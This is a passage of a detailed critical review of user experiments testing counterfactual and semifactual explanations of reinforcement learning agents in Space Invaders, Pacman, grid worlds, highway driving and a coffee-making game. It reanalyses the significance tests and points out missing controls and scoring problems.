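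None of these tests suits the data, because the same people answered twice. McNemar's test is designed for paired answers and uses only the people who switched between the correct answer and any other. The paper does not report how many switched, but the totals limit the possible numbers. With generated states, only three people did not answer correctly at the end, so at most three can have switched away from the correct answer. The exact p-value is between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on how many did. For the nearest neighbours, it is between 0.06 and 0.44.

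So the improvement with generated states is unlikely to be chance, but the decline with nearest neighbours could well be. These numbers are too weak to support the paper's remark that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation". The difference between the groups is clearer. Fisher's exact test on the second answers gives p = 0.0006 for choosing the flawed agent (27 against 14) and p = 0.001 for naming the ship (18 against 5). The paper does not say whether people were assigned to the groups at random, though the groups' first answers were similar.

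### Why the task suited the method

In the states generated for the flawed agent, aliens and barriers changed from picture to picture, but the ship never moved. This was because the generator alters only what affects the agent's choice, and the flawed agent could not see the ship. Huber and colleagues, including Olson, later pointed out that participants could complete the task just by noticing which object stayed the same while others changed. They did not need to work out how an object had to change for the agent to act differently, which matters for understanding an agent's strategy.

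An unchanged object shows at most that the agent ignores it, because an agent could see its ship and still not use that information. In this experiment, the facilitator had already told participants that the fault was in the sensors, and the questionnaire offered four objects to choose from. A developer who did not know what kind of fault to look for would have a harder problem, and might not think of an object that never changes.

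The nearest-neighbour search had the opposite problem: the frames it found often showed the ship in a different place. An agent that cannot see its ship has the same internal representation for two frames that differ only in the ship's position, so the search did not favour frames that kept the ship where it was. The tutorial had taught participants that the changes show what the agent responds to, so many of them would have concluded that the flawed agent responded to its ship.

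Olson and colleagues attribute the confusion mostly to poor matches, such as a frame in which the game had restarted or many aliens had appeared or vanished. The poor matches and the misleading ship probably both contributed. But the ship was misleading because of this agent's particular fault, and the nearest neighbours might have done better with a different one. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether real frames generally make worse explanations than generated ones. It shows that a perfectly realistic picture can mislead people if irrelevant things change along with the relevant ones.

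CSE's success is also hard to square with its low validity for these two agents.

### What else could explain the improvement

No group in the experiment answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. Between their two answers, participants spent at least ten minutes studying screenshots and considered 20 times which of four objects an agent was attending to. That alone might have made some of them think of the ship. The nearest-neighbour group is a partial control, because its members followed the same steps and only five of them named the ship. But their pictures often pointed away from the ship, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the extra time and thought. The comparison therefore shows that generated states worked much better than nearest neighbours, but not how much better they worked than no explanation.

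The Space Invaders experiment could feasibly have included a group that saw no explanations. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the same university, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups. Two groups each saw one type of explanation, one saw both and one saw neither.

The chart of participants' own ticks may also have helped. It combined their 20 judgements into one comparison, where a low bar for the ship stood out, and participants in both groups wrote that it had strongly influenced their decision. The chart cannot have been enough alone, because the nearest-neighbour group had it too. But generated states might help much less without it, and a user who asks about a single puzzling action would have no chart.

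Other work from Oregon State suggests that such aids can help. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a structured review, adapted from the US Army's after-action review, that takes people through what happened, why, and what could be better. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who followed this process found more bugs, with higher precision, than people who had the same explanations without it.

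The blue highlights raise a similar problem, because they accompanied every counterfactual. After each explanation, participants reported which part they had used, and the most common answer in the generated-state group was "mostly highlights" (204 of 600 responses, or 34%). The highlights depend on the counterfactual, since the software makes them by subtracting one frame from the other. Still, a participant could have found the flaw just by checking whether the ship was ever blue. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people reasoned about what the agent would have done in the altered situation, which is how counterfactuals are supposed to help.

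Participants' opinions of the explanations don't help to separate these possibilities, because all 60 said they found the explanations useful. In the nearest-neighbour group of 30, fewer people chose the right agent at the end than at the start, so this group was satisfied with explanations that hadn't improved its understanding.

For the flawed agent only, Olson and colleagues also doubled the setting that makes the generator rely on the agent's action probabilities, from 50 to 100, so that the counterfactuals would show obvious changes. Larger changes do not explain why the ship stayed still, but they probably made its stillness more noticeable, because everything around it changed visibly. A user who does not know which agent is flawed could not tune the generator this way.

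### Finding flaws as a test of understanding

The task's strengths are that the researchers know the correct answer, because they built the flaw themselves, and that participants cannot score well just by finding an explanation convincing. Olson and colleagues had considered asking people to predict the agent's next action, but cited Anderson and colleagues' finding that people given explanations sometimes predicted worse than chance. Atari agents can succeed in ways that make little sense to a person, so a wrong prediction may be only weak evidence that the explanation failed.

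The experiment tested only one flaw in one game, with one agent of each kind. The researchers chose a flaw that the videos did not reveal, so participants could learn about it only from the explanations, which gave the explanations the best chance of making a difference. Counterfactuals may add nothing when a fault shows in ordinary play. The result also doesn't show whether people would find a fault in how an agent uses what it sees, such as noticing bullets but dodging them too late.

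The result also provides little evidence about calibrated trust, which the study did not measure. Khanna and colleagues argue that people need to locate an agent's faults to decide when to rely on it. Here the flawed agent scored about as well as the normal one, so a person who refused to rely on it in ordinary Space Invaders would gain nothing. Knowing about the fault would help only in situations where the ship's position mattered more than it did in training, and participants never had to identify those situations.

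Dodge and colleagues set a harder task, asking people to rank six "mutant" agents that play generalised tic-tac-toe, which they produced by altering agents in controlled ways. They call the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people detect the explanation's "resolution", as with a microscope. Their ten participants ranked the agents well overall but needed finer explanations to separate the closely matched ones. The explanations displayed the agents' own predictions and scores instead of counterfactual states, and the study was mainly qualitative because it had so few participants. The same design could show how subtle a fault can be before people using CSE stop finding it.

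## Experiments on identifying strategies and predicting actions

Participants in the Space Invaders experiment could find the flawed agent by noticing which object never changed. Huber and colleagues wanted a more demanding task, so they asked people what three agents without flaws were trying to achieve. Gajcin and Dusparic later adapted this design and asked people to predict an agent's next action.

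### Three Pacman agents with different goals

The experiment used Huber and colleagues' three Pacman agents, which all saw the whole maze but earned rewards for different things. The last two columns of the table show averages over 50 games.

| Agent | Rewarded for | Correct answer | Game score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's default rewards | Blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
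| Power-pill | Eating power pills | Power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | Every step it survives | Ghosts | 944 | 6,490 |

The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 30 in each of three groups. Everyone read the rules, played Pacman and had to pass a quiz before going on. They then studied the agents one at a time, in random order. For each agent, they saw five states and the action it took in each. A program called HIGHLIGHTS-Div chose these states as decisive moments from the agent's recorded games, so the researchers could not choose states that favoured their own method.

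One group saw only these states. The other two groups also saw one counterfactual for each state, generated by CSE for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other. A slider under the picture faded the original into the counterfactual. The first group still had useful information, so the experiment measures what counterfactuals add to five well-chosen examples of play.

Participants then ticked up to two objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They got a point if they ticked the correct object and no wrong one. Ticking Pacman didn't affect the score, because every agent uses Pacman's position. Participants could get one point for each of the three agents, and each point added ten cents to the $5 fee.

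There are 21 possible selections, 6 with one object ticked and 15 with two. Only two earn the point: the correct object alone, and the correct object with Pacman. Someone who chose among the 21 at random would therefore average 2/21 of a point per agent, or about 0.29 out of 3. A more sensible guesser, who picks one object at random from the five other than Pacman, would average 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

### How well people identified the strategies

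The group without counterfactuals averaged 0.80 points, the CSE group 1.18 and the GANterfactual-RL group 1.65. Participants who saw only the five states therefore scored little better than they would have by sensible guessing, and the best group still missed almost half the points.

Huber and colleagues compared the groups with Mann-Whitney U tests, which pair every person in one group with every person in the other and count who scored higher. Their effect size, r, is the share of pairs in which one group's member scored higher minus the share in which the other's did.

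| Comparison | Prediction | U | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL and no counterfactuals | GANterfactual-RL higher | 181 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| GANterfactual-RL and CSE | GANterfactual-RL higher | 232 | 0.038 | 0.28 |
| CSE and no counterfactuals | No counterfactuals higher | not given | 0.953 | not given |

An r of 0.48 means that a random member of the GANterfactual-RL group outscores a random member of the group without counterfactuals about 74% of the time, if ties count as half a win. The figure is 64% against the CSE group.

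The first result (p = 0.001) is fairly strong. The second (p = 0.038) is weaker, because Huber and colleagues made three comparisons on this task and don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. With a standard correction, only the first result would still be significant.

In the third comparison, Huber and colleagues had expected CSE's pictures to mislead people, since most of the pictures do not change the agent's action as claimed. The result went against this prediction. All the tests were one-tailed, so each tested for a difference only in the predicted direction, and a p-value of 0.953 means that the observed difference was in the opposite direction. Huber and colleagues then concluded that even CSE's counterfactuals gave people a better understanding than none, but their test cannot support this because it did not test for a benefit. Reversing it gives a p-value of about 0.05.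 Since they had not predicted a benefit, though, the test should be two-tailed, which gives a p-value of about 0.09.

Huber's (2024) dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, builds on this claim. He argues that two different generators improved understanding, and takes this as evidence that the benefit extends to counterfactuals from other methods. But the experiment clearly shows a benefit for only one of the two generators.

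### Were the groups comparable?

Huber and colleagues analysed all 30 people in the group without counterfactuals, 28 in the CSE group and 23 in the GANterfactual-RL group. They had excluded people who wrote nonsensical answers, finished much faster than average, or did not look at any of the counterfactuals. The last reason could apply only to the groups with counterfactuals. People who skip the explanations are probably careless in general, and equally careless people in the group without counterfactuals stayed in and may have lowered its average. The researchers do not report how many people they excluded for each reason.

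The exclusions cannot explain the whole gap between 0.80 and 1.65. If the seven people excluded from the GANterfactual-RL group had been included and scored zero, the group's average would still have been 23 × 1.65/30, or 1.27. The exclusions matter more for the comparison between the two methods. If everyone excluded had scored at the level of blind guessing, the averages would have been 1.33 for GANterfactual-RL and 1.12 for CSE, a gap less than half the size of the published one.

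The groups also differed in how positive they expected AI's long-term impact on humanity to be, which participants rated before the tasks. The GANterfactual-RL group was the most positive and the group without counterfactuals the least. Women made up 26% of the GANterfactual-RL group, 32% of the CSE group and 40% of the group without counterfactuals. Optimism about AI seems unlikely to help anyone recognise a Pacman strategy, though it might make people more willing to study the explanations. The groups were similar in age and experience with Pacman. They also spent similar amounts of time on the tasks, so the better scores probably do not come from longer study.

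### What the strategy score measures

Pacman has to eat a power pill before he can eat a ghost, so someone who ticks both blue ghosts and power pills for the blue-ghost agent has understood it rather well. That person gets no point, but someone who ticks blue ghosts and Pacman does. In their appendix, Huber and colleagues report that the differences between groups in how often people ticked Pacman resembled the differences in score. Some of the advantage of counterfactuals may therefore come from leading people to tick Pacman instead of a wrong object.

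The scoring also does not check whether people understood how an object had to change, although Huber and colleagues say their tasks require this. A participant could tick "ghosts" for the fear-ghost agent just because ghosts kept changing in its pictures, without knowing whether the agent avoids ghosts or chases them. Participants described each agent in their own words, which might reveal who understood the strategy, but Huber and colleagues report no scores for these descriptions.

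The answer key may also be flawed, because Huber and colleagues derived the correct answers from the rewards, and an agent does not necessarily pursue whatever earns the highest single reward. For another study in his dissertation, Huber describes a Pacman agent trained on scaled-down default rewards with a penalty for dying. It pursued normal pills above all, although each is worth the least, because the maze contains so many of them. That agent had a different design, so the blue-ghost agent may well have hunted blue ghosts as intended. If it did not, participants in all three groups who understood it correctly lost a point.

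These details also make the score hard to compare with other studies. Huber and colleagues note that people reached 37% of the maximum in an earlier experiment with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced a decision. They report 50% for their own counterfactuals, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. People reached 60% with reward decomposition, which shows how much of each kind of reward the agent expects and works only for agents built to provide it.

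Huber concludes from such comparisons that agents with built-in explanations should be preferred where possible. But the percentages do not show which explanation works better, because participants in the two studies answered different questions. Those in the reward decomposition study chose which of two rewards an agent preferred, or said that it was indifferent. Guessing would get a third of those answers right, against about a tenth in the counterfactual study.

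### Choosing an agent for a goal

In the second task, which Huber and colleagues treat as a measure of calibrated trust, participants saw the agents in pairs. For each pair, they chose which agent should play on their behalf to get more points and which to survive longer. They could look again at the same states and explanations, and at their own descriptions of the agents. The researchers dropped one of the six questions because the blue-ghost and power-pill agents survive for almost the same time, so the maximum score was five and guessing would average 2.5.

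Counterfactuals did not help participants choose agents. One-tailed tests of the predicted advantage of GANterfactual-RL gave p-values of 0.852 against no counterfactuals and 0.876 against CSE. Comparing CSE with no counterfactuals gave 0.536. The first two values, well above 0.5, mean that the GANterfactual-RL group did slightly worse than the other two groups despite understanding the strategies best, though the difference could easily be chance. Huber and colleagues planned group sizes that gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

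Huber and colleagues blame people's limited knowledge of the game, particularly their assumption that surviving longer earns more points. The fear-ghost agent survives about nine times as long as the others but scores the least.

This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the task could not have worked well. Someone who understands all three strategies perfectly but believes that survival brings points would answer both survival questions correctly, because they know that the fear-ghost agent avoids ghosts. They would then wrongly choose the same agent in two of the questions about points. They might answer the last question, whether the blue-ghost or the power-pill agent scores more, correctly or incorrectly. Their total would be two or three out of five, the same as guessing.

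Huber and colleagues report only the total for the two goals. Separate results would test their explanation. If it is correct, a better understanding of the strategies should have improved answers about survival but not answers about points.

People did benefit on a similar task in the saliency map experiment, where those who saw decisive moments chose agents better than those who saw moments that came up often. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference. Choosing good examples of an agent's play may therefore help more with this task than explaining each example.

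### Satisfaction

After each task, participants rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. After the strategy task, the group without counterfactuals averaged 3.77 and the CSE group 3.20 (p = 0.004, r = 0.41). After the agent choice, the averages were 3.75 and 3.14 (p = 0.008, r = 0.36).

Huber and colleagues understate the result when they say that the GANterfactual-RL group was not more satisfied than the group without counterfactuals. Their tests for higher satisfaction gave p-values of 0.996 after the first task and 0.967 after the second. Testing for lower satisfaction instead gives about 0.004 and 0.03, so this group was probably less satisfied as well, even though it understood the agents better and had the most positive view of AI. In his dissertation, Huber describes satisfaction as significantly higher without counterfactuals than with either method.

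Participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual artefacts. One wrote that the pictures "would have worked better if there were fewer or no artifacts". Huber and colleagues also suggest that interpreting counterfactuals takes mental effort, and that people might prefer to ask for an explanation when they want one.

Huber adds that each participant saw only one condition, so people without counterfactuals did not know what they lacked, while the others could find flaws in the ones they saw. He proposes letting the same people try several kinds of explanation. In this study, one group rated a few clear screenshots and the others rated screenshots plus blurry altered versions, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether people would give up counterfactuals once they had them.

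### Predicting actions in a grid world

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in Stochastic GridWorld, where the agent lines up with a dragon and shoots it. They recruited 153 people through the recruitment website Prolific. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they analysed 58 people who had seen GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals and 63 who had seen RACCER's. Both groups faced these checks, so the exclusions are less likely to bias the comparison than those in the Pacman study.

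Participants studied two well-trained agents, A and B. Agent A goes around a wall to lose fewer points, while B chops through it to finish sooner. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) attributes this difference to their rewards. One agent lost five points for destroying a wall and one for destroying a tree, while the other lost the same amount for both.

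For each agent, participants saw ten states and the action it took in each. Each state was shown with two counterfactual states, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. Participants then saw ten new states without explanations and predicted the agent's action in each. This is a better test of understanding than the Pacman task, because people had to apply what they had learned to new situations and could not succeed by naming the object that changed most.

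The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94% (one-tailed p = 0.0185). Gajcin and Dusparic report no effect size, but if they compared one score per person, the p-value corresponds to an r of about 0.22. RACCER's advantage is probably real and amounts to about one more correct prediction per person (15.2 out of 20, against 14.2).

Participants also chose which agent would keep costs low and which would finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62% (p = 0.6509). Each participant answered two questions, so the groups gave 67 correct answers out of 126 and 68 out of 116. Neither group was clearly better than guessing, which would get half right. Because the two questions mirror each other, anyone who mixed up the agents probably got both wrong. This makes the percentages less certain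 than the number of answers suggests.

Unlike the Pacman questions, these needed little knowledge of the game, because a person only had to remember which agent went around walls. Yet people who correctly predicted about three-quarters of the actions could hardly tell the agents apart. Much of their success at prediction must have come from behavior the agents share, such as shooting when the dragon is in line and the way is clear. Some of this behavior follows from the rules of the game, so people might have predicted it without any counterfactuals.

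The study compares two kinds of counterfactual, but no group went without explanations, so it cannot show that either kind is better than none. Participants might have predicted far less than RACCER's 76% from the ten states alone, or just as much.

The experiment also doesn't test whether plausibility matters, because Gajcin and Dusparic filtered the material so that participants saw only realistic states. They describe filtering the game states, but those came from the agents' own play and were already realistic, so the aim was presumably to remove unrealistic counterfactuals. This would have hidden one of GANterfactual-RL's main weaknesses, since only 32% of its counterfactuals in this game were realistic in Gajcin's later evaluation.

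Gajcin and Dusparic attribute RACCER's advantage to the properties designed for reinforcement learning, such as reachability. But participants saw only the counterfactual states, not the route to them, and the two methods differ in other ways. RACCER's counterfactuals are always valid, while many of GANterfactual-RL's are not, and the researchers do not mention removing the invalid ones. If participants saw these, RACCER may have done better just because more of its explanations were true.

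Finally, participants rated the explanations on seven qualities. They found RACCER's more useful (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.0190). With a correction for seven comparisons, only the difference in usefulness would remain significant. Ratings of how actionable (p = 0.0729), reliable (p = 0.1446) and trustworthy (p = 0.7901) the explanations seemed did not differ significantly. Gajcin and Dusparic give no test result for the seventh quality, how satisfying the explanations were.

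The trustworthiness ratings measure stated trust in the explanations, not in the agents. RACCER's counterfactuals helped people predict actions slightly better but did not seem more trustworthy. This need not be a failure, since both groups saw agents that played well, and more trust would not necessarily have been more justified.

### Follow-ups since 2024

Huber mentions two later projects that built on his work. Samadi and colleagues (2024) combined GANterfactual-RL with saliency maps to develop a new counterfactual generator. Pierson and colleagues (2024) extended his study design, starting from the saliency map experiment, to examine another way of summarising an agent's overall strategy. As he describes them, neither project repeats the comparison between counterfactual states and no counterfactuals. The clear benefit over no counterfactuals in the Pacman study is based on 53 people,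 23 who saw GANterfactual-RL's pictures and 30 who saw none.

Gajcin's thesis includes the same RACCER experiment and adds one on semifactuals, or "even if" explanations. A semifactual describes an altered state in which the agent still does not take the action someone asked about. For example, Pacman would not have gone right even if the ghost had been two corridors further away. Participants rated Gajcin's semifactuals highly, but she found no significant effect on their understanding of the agent compared with semifactuals from an existing method.

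## Experiments with other forms of counterfactual explanation

An altered picture shows people something the agent responds to, but they have to work out why it matters. Other researchers have shown people what would have happened after a different action, or told them which rewards the agent would have gained or lost. One study showed the situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted, and semifactuals show changes that would have made no difference. Several of these experiments included a group that saw no explanation, but the RACCER experiment did not.

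### Showing what would have happened

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested a method called COViz on agents that drive a car in a highway simulator. The software makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy from there, and records seven steps. A video shows this alternative path together with the real one, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been.

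The three agents earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes per agent, then judged which of two rewards the agent cared about more. To pick the scenes, the software compared the states at the end of the two paths,

|V(s_real) − V(s_alternative)|,

where V is the agent's own estimate of its future reward from a state. It chose the scenes with the largest differences, where the choice of action mattered most.

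The 30 people who saw COViz answered 42% of the questions correctly, and the 27 who saw the same kind of scenes without the alternative path answered 31% correctly. Amitai and colleagues conclude that COViz is beneficial in itself, but they report no significance test for this comparison. They also describe the COViz group's score as better than random, which is true if participants could answer that the agent had no preference, as in the earlier study of reward decomposition, because guessing would then get a third right. If participants could only choose between two rewards, guessing would get half right, which is more than the COViz group did.

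A driving agent can also undo one forced action quickly. When the researchers picked scenes by how much the agent's Q-values differed between actions, the agent steered straight back to its original course, so the paths with and without the forced action looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) changes whole sequences of actions. It takes the last few actions before a failure, such as a car crash, and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided the failure. It gives priority to sequences that change few actions, change recent ones, and still work if the other cars behave differently.

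Sixty people studied ten crashes in the same highway simulator. Half saw ACTER's alternative sequences, while the other half saw only which action could have been changed, not what the agent should have done instead. Everyone then looked at nine new crashes without explanations and said which action to change and how.

| | Saw the alternative sequence | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
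| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Said correctly how to prevent the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people per group, the difference in the first row amounts to one answer in 270. People who had seen ten working solutions were no better at finding a solution themselves. The task was hard because only one alternative sequence would have prevented each crash. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows that the alternative actions added nothing, but not whether either explanation helped.

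Participants who saw ACTER's sequences reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.0342). Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence and find it worrying, especially because an earlier study of classifiers found the same. But confidence was one of eight ratings they tested, and none of the eight would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The evidence that counterfactual sequences make people overconfident is therefore weak, though it is clear enough that the sequences did not help participants with the task.

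The same problem affects *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023). Its software, CAPS, draws the policy as a graph of simplified states and shows users how long the agent would take to reach its goal from each state and how likely it would be to fail. People who saw the graph identified the agent's state and next action 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. That result is for the graph, but for the counterfactual questions, the researchers report that at least 68.2% of users felt more confident after asking three.

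### Starting the agent somewhere else

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) change where the agent starts instead of what it does. They were concerned about agents that do well where they were trained but fail elsewhere. In their four-room grid world, a separate program moves the agent to a place it would rarely reach, and then the agent's own policy takes over.

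One group watched ten videos of this kind. Two comparison groups each watched ten videos in which the agent started in its usual room. The researchers chose these videos at random for one group, and for the other they chose moments when the agent was most certain of its action. The study had no group that watched no videos.

Participants then saw the agent in an unfamiliar room and picked which of three videos showed what it did next. The group that had seen counterfactual trajectories was right 36% of the time, compared with 4% for the group that had seen random videos and 15% for the group that had seen moments of certainty. The difference is statistically significant, with only ten people per group. But guessing would get 33% right, so people did not learn much from the counterfactual trajectories.

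The ordinary videos apparently misled people. The agent mostly reached its goal in its usual room and mostly failed in the test room, and one of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. Someone who assumed the agent would do equally well everywhere would pick that answer every time. People who saw counterfactual trajectories seem to have dropped this assumption without replacing it with a better one.

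In a second task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from each of the four rooms. The three groups scored 69%, 63% and 64%, with no significant difference. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one room. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, better than any group.

### Adding the reasons for the choice

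A video of an alternative path shows what the agent gave up, but not whether the agent cared about it. Amitai and colleagues therefore also tested COViz together with reward decomposition, which splits the agent's predicted reward by source. The agent's neural network has a separate output for each kind of reward c, and its overall prediction for an action is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

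The explanation shows people each prediction as a separate bar. For an action such as moving right, one bar might show the reward the agent predicts for speed and another the reward it predicts for being in the right-hand lane.

| Participants saw | First study: correct | First study: satisfaction (1–7) | Second study: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | 5.40 | – |
| COViz | 42% | 4.90 | 40% |
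| Reward decomposition | 45% | 5.06 | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 5.29 | 63% |

In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. The combination of COViz and reward decomposition did significantly better than either method alone (p < 0.001 for both) and better than the scenes without explanations (p = 0.002). A random member of the combined group would outscore a random member of the scenes-only group about 83% of the time, counting ties as half a win. COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly.

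In the second study, 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation, each with a different agent. They always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them with it. But the result was almost the same as in the first study, which did not have this problem.

The combination differed from its parts in one other way. The group that saw only reward decomposition got bars for the action the agent chose, while the combined group got bars for the alternative action as well. This second set of bars may matter a lot. A tall bar for speed shows that the agent expects to be rewarded for speed, but it might expect the same reward whatever it does. The difference

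Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, a′)

shows which rewards the agent gains or loses by choosing a instead of a′. So the improvement might come from comparing the bars, with the video adding little or nothing. A group that saw both sets of bars without the video would have separated the two.

Participants did not much like the combination. In the second study, they scored best with it, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination "too confusing". In the first study, the group without an explanation had the highest average satisfaction and the lowest score, although satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups.

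Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, put the reasons into words, and their method works with agents that were not built for reward decomposition. While the agent trains, they train a separate network called an influence predictor for each source of reward c. It learns

U_c(s_t, a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + γ max_{a′} U_c(s_{t+1}, a′),

which estimates how strongly that source affects the agent after action a_t in state s_t. The absolute value means that a danger counts as a strong influence, just as a goal does.

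When a user asks why the agent did not go down, the software simulates the agent's path and the user's path, then compares the average influence of each source along each path. It turns the result into a sentence, for example that going down would lead past dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

In a grid-world experiment, 81 people predicted whether the agent would go up or down to reach its goal, without knowing which coloured objects it avoided. The researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after this first prediction, so that everyone got it wrong. Everyone then saw which way the agent went. One group saw nothing more, and each of the others also saw an experiential explanation, a map of the agent's predicted rewards, or the average predicted reward for each path. All participants then made predictions for two new layouts in which the same objects were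 dangerous.

| Participants saw | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average predicted reward for each path | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Map of predicted rewards | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Only what the agent did | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The task is well designed because participants had to apply what they had learned to new layouts, and the control group received the same feedback about the agent's choices. The improvement over no explanation is large, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Fisher's exact test comparing the experiential and control groups gives p = 0.04, and the difference would no longer be significant if one fewer person in the experiential group had been right both times. A chi-square test across all four groups gives p of about 0.19. The experiential explanations were not significantly better than either of the other two kinds of explanation.

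The average predicted rewards are a useful comparison because they contrast the same two paths as the experiential explanations. People who saw "9.85" and "9.69" did only slightly better than people who saw no explanation, so the experiential explanations probably helped by naming the dangerous object rather than by contrasting two paths. The sentence "the agent avoids blue squares" might have worked as well.

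Such a sentence also has to be true, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how often the influence predictors together favoured the action the agent took. They found agreement of 72% to 76%, rising above 90% in states where the influences were strongest. They also tried the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with many more sources of reward, but report only automatic checks there.

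### Showing the situation the agent needed

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, reports the largest improvement over no explanation. Its method uses an ordinary world model to predict where the action the user wanted would have led, then uses the reverse world model described earlier to work backwards from there.

Each agent had to make coffee in a game, following fictional recipes with ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed. Participants had to identify what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being correct.

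The researchers randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. Both groups watched a video of the agent and saw four snapshots from the video. One group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the agent would have needed to see to act differently.

| What the researchers changed | With generated images (37 people) | Without (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
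| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference is significant in every scenario and would remain so after correcting for four tests. Participants in the two groups took about the same time, so longer study does not explain the better answers.

It is less clear what the task measures, because participants could solve it without learning anything about how the agent makes decisions. The agent had only seen the unaltered kitchen, and the reverse world model learned from the same experience, so the model's images show roughly what the kitchen used to look like. Participants had these images in front of them while they answered and could simply compare the two pictures. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped them just as much.

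The scenario with the non-essential object is the best test of whether people understood the policy, because they had to realise that the agent depended on an object the recipe did not need. Ten of 37 people got this right with the images, compared with one of 33 without them. The images helped, but almost three-quarters of the people who had them still did not recognise this dependence. The study did not ask anyone to predict what the agent would do in another kitchen.

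The researchers train the reverse world model to reconstruct earlier frames accurately, but they do not check during training which action the policy would choose in the frames the model generates. As with GANterfactual-RL, a convincing frame could therefore misrepresent what the policy would do.

The study's other three results come from questionnaires. People who saw the generated images were more satisfied with the error reports (p ≈ 0.0036), expressed more trust (p ≈ 0.034) and reported a lower mental load (p ≈ 0.0001). The mental load score is the average of six ratings, so the lower score shows that the task felt easier.

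The trust result is hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues had predicted higher trust in the agent, but every participant had just watched the agent fail four times, so if the images made people trust it more, that trust was probably misplaced. However, one of the questionnaire's statements was "I am wary of the tool", and some participants may have taken "the tool" to mean the error report. It would be reasonable to have more trust in a report that had helped them find the fault. We can't tell from the questionnaire whether participants were rating the agent or the report.

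### "Even if" explanations

Semifactuals could make people accept an agent's decision without understanding it any better. In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) cite the psychologists McCloy and Byrne, who found that semifactuals make an outcome seem more correct and harder to change.

Gajcin and colleagues developed two methods for generating semifactuals. SGRL-Advance searches forwards in time and SGRL-Rewind searches backwards, as RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind do. Both keep only states in which the agent takes the same action as before, and select for surprising changes, because "even if the field had suffered a drought" is more informative than "even if it had rained slightly less". Gajcin and colleagues compared these methods with S-GEN, which was designed for classifiers and does not account for whether play could lead from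 one state to the other.

Ninety people in three groups studied nine examples from the grid world with the dragon. Each example explained why the agent did not chop or shoot. Participants then predicted the agent's actions in new states without explanations.

| Semifactuals from | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| SGRL-Advance | 77.58% |
| SGRL-Rewind | 75.00% |
| S-GEN | 68.62% |

None of the differences was significant. But the gap between SGRL-Advance and S-GEN was 9 percentage points, larger than the 5-point gap that was significant in the RACCER experiment, which had about twice as many people per group. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the new methods are better. It also can't show whether semifactuals help at all, because every group saw some.

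The high ratings that Gajcin reports in her thesis look less impressive in the 2024 paper. According to that paper, all the average ratings were above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the midpoint of that scale is 3. The ratings also did not differ significantly between the three methods.

Outside reinforcement learning, Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, had the same people rate semifactual and counterfactual explanations for a series of loan decisions. Participants found semifactuals more useful when the bank had accepted the loan. This makes sense, since an accepted applicant does not need to know how to change the decision but might like to know how much more they could have borrowed. The result may not apply to an onlooker who wants to know how an agent plays, and the study measured only how useful people found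 the explanations.

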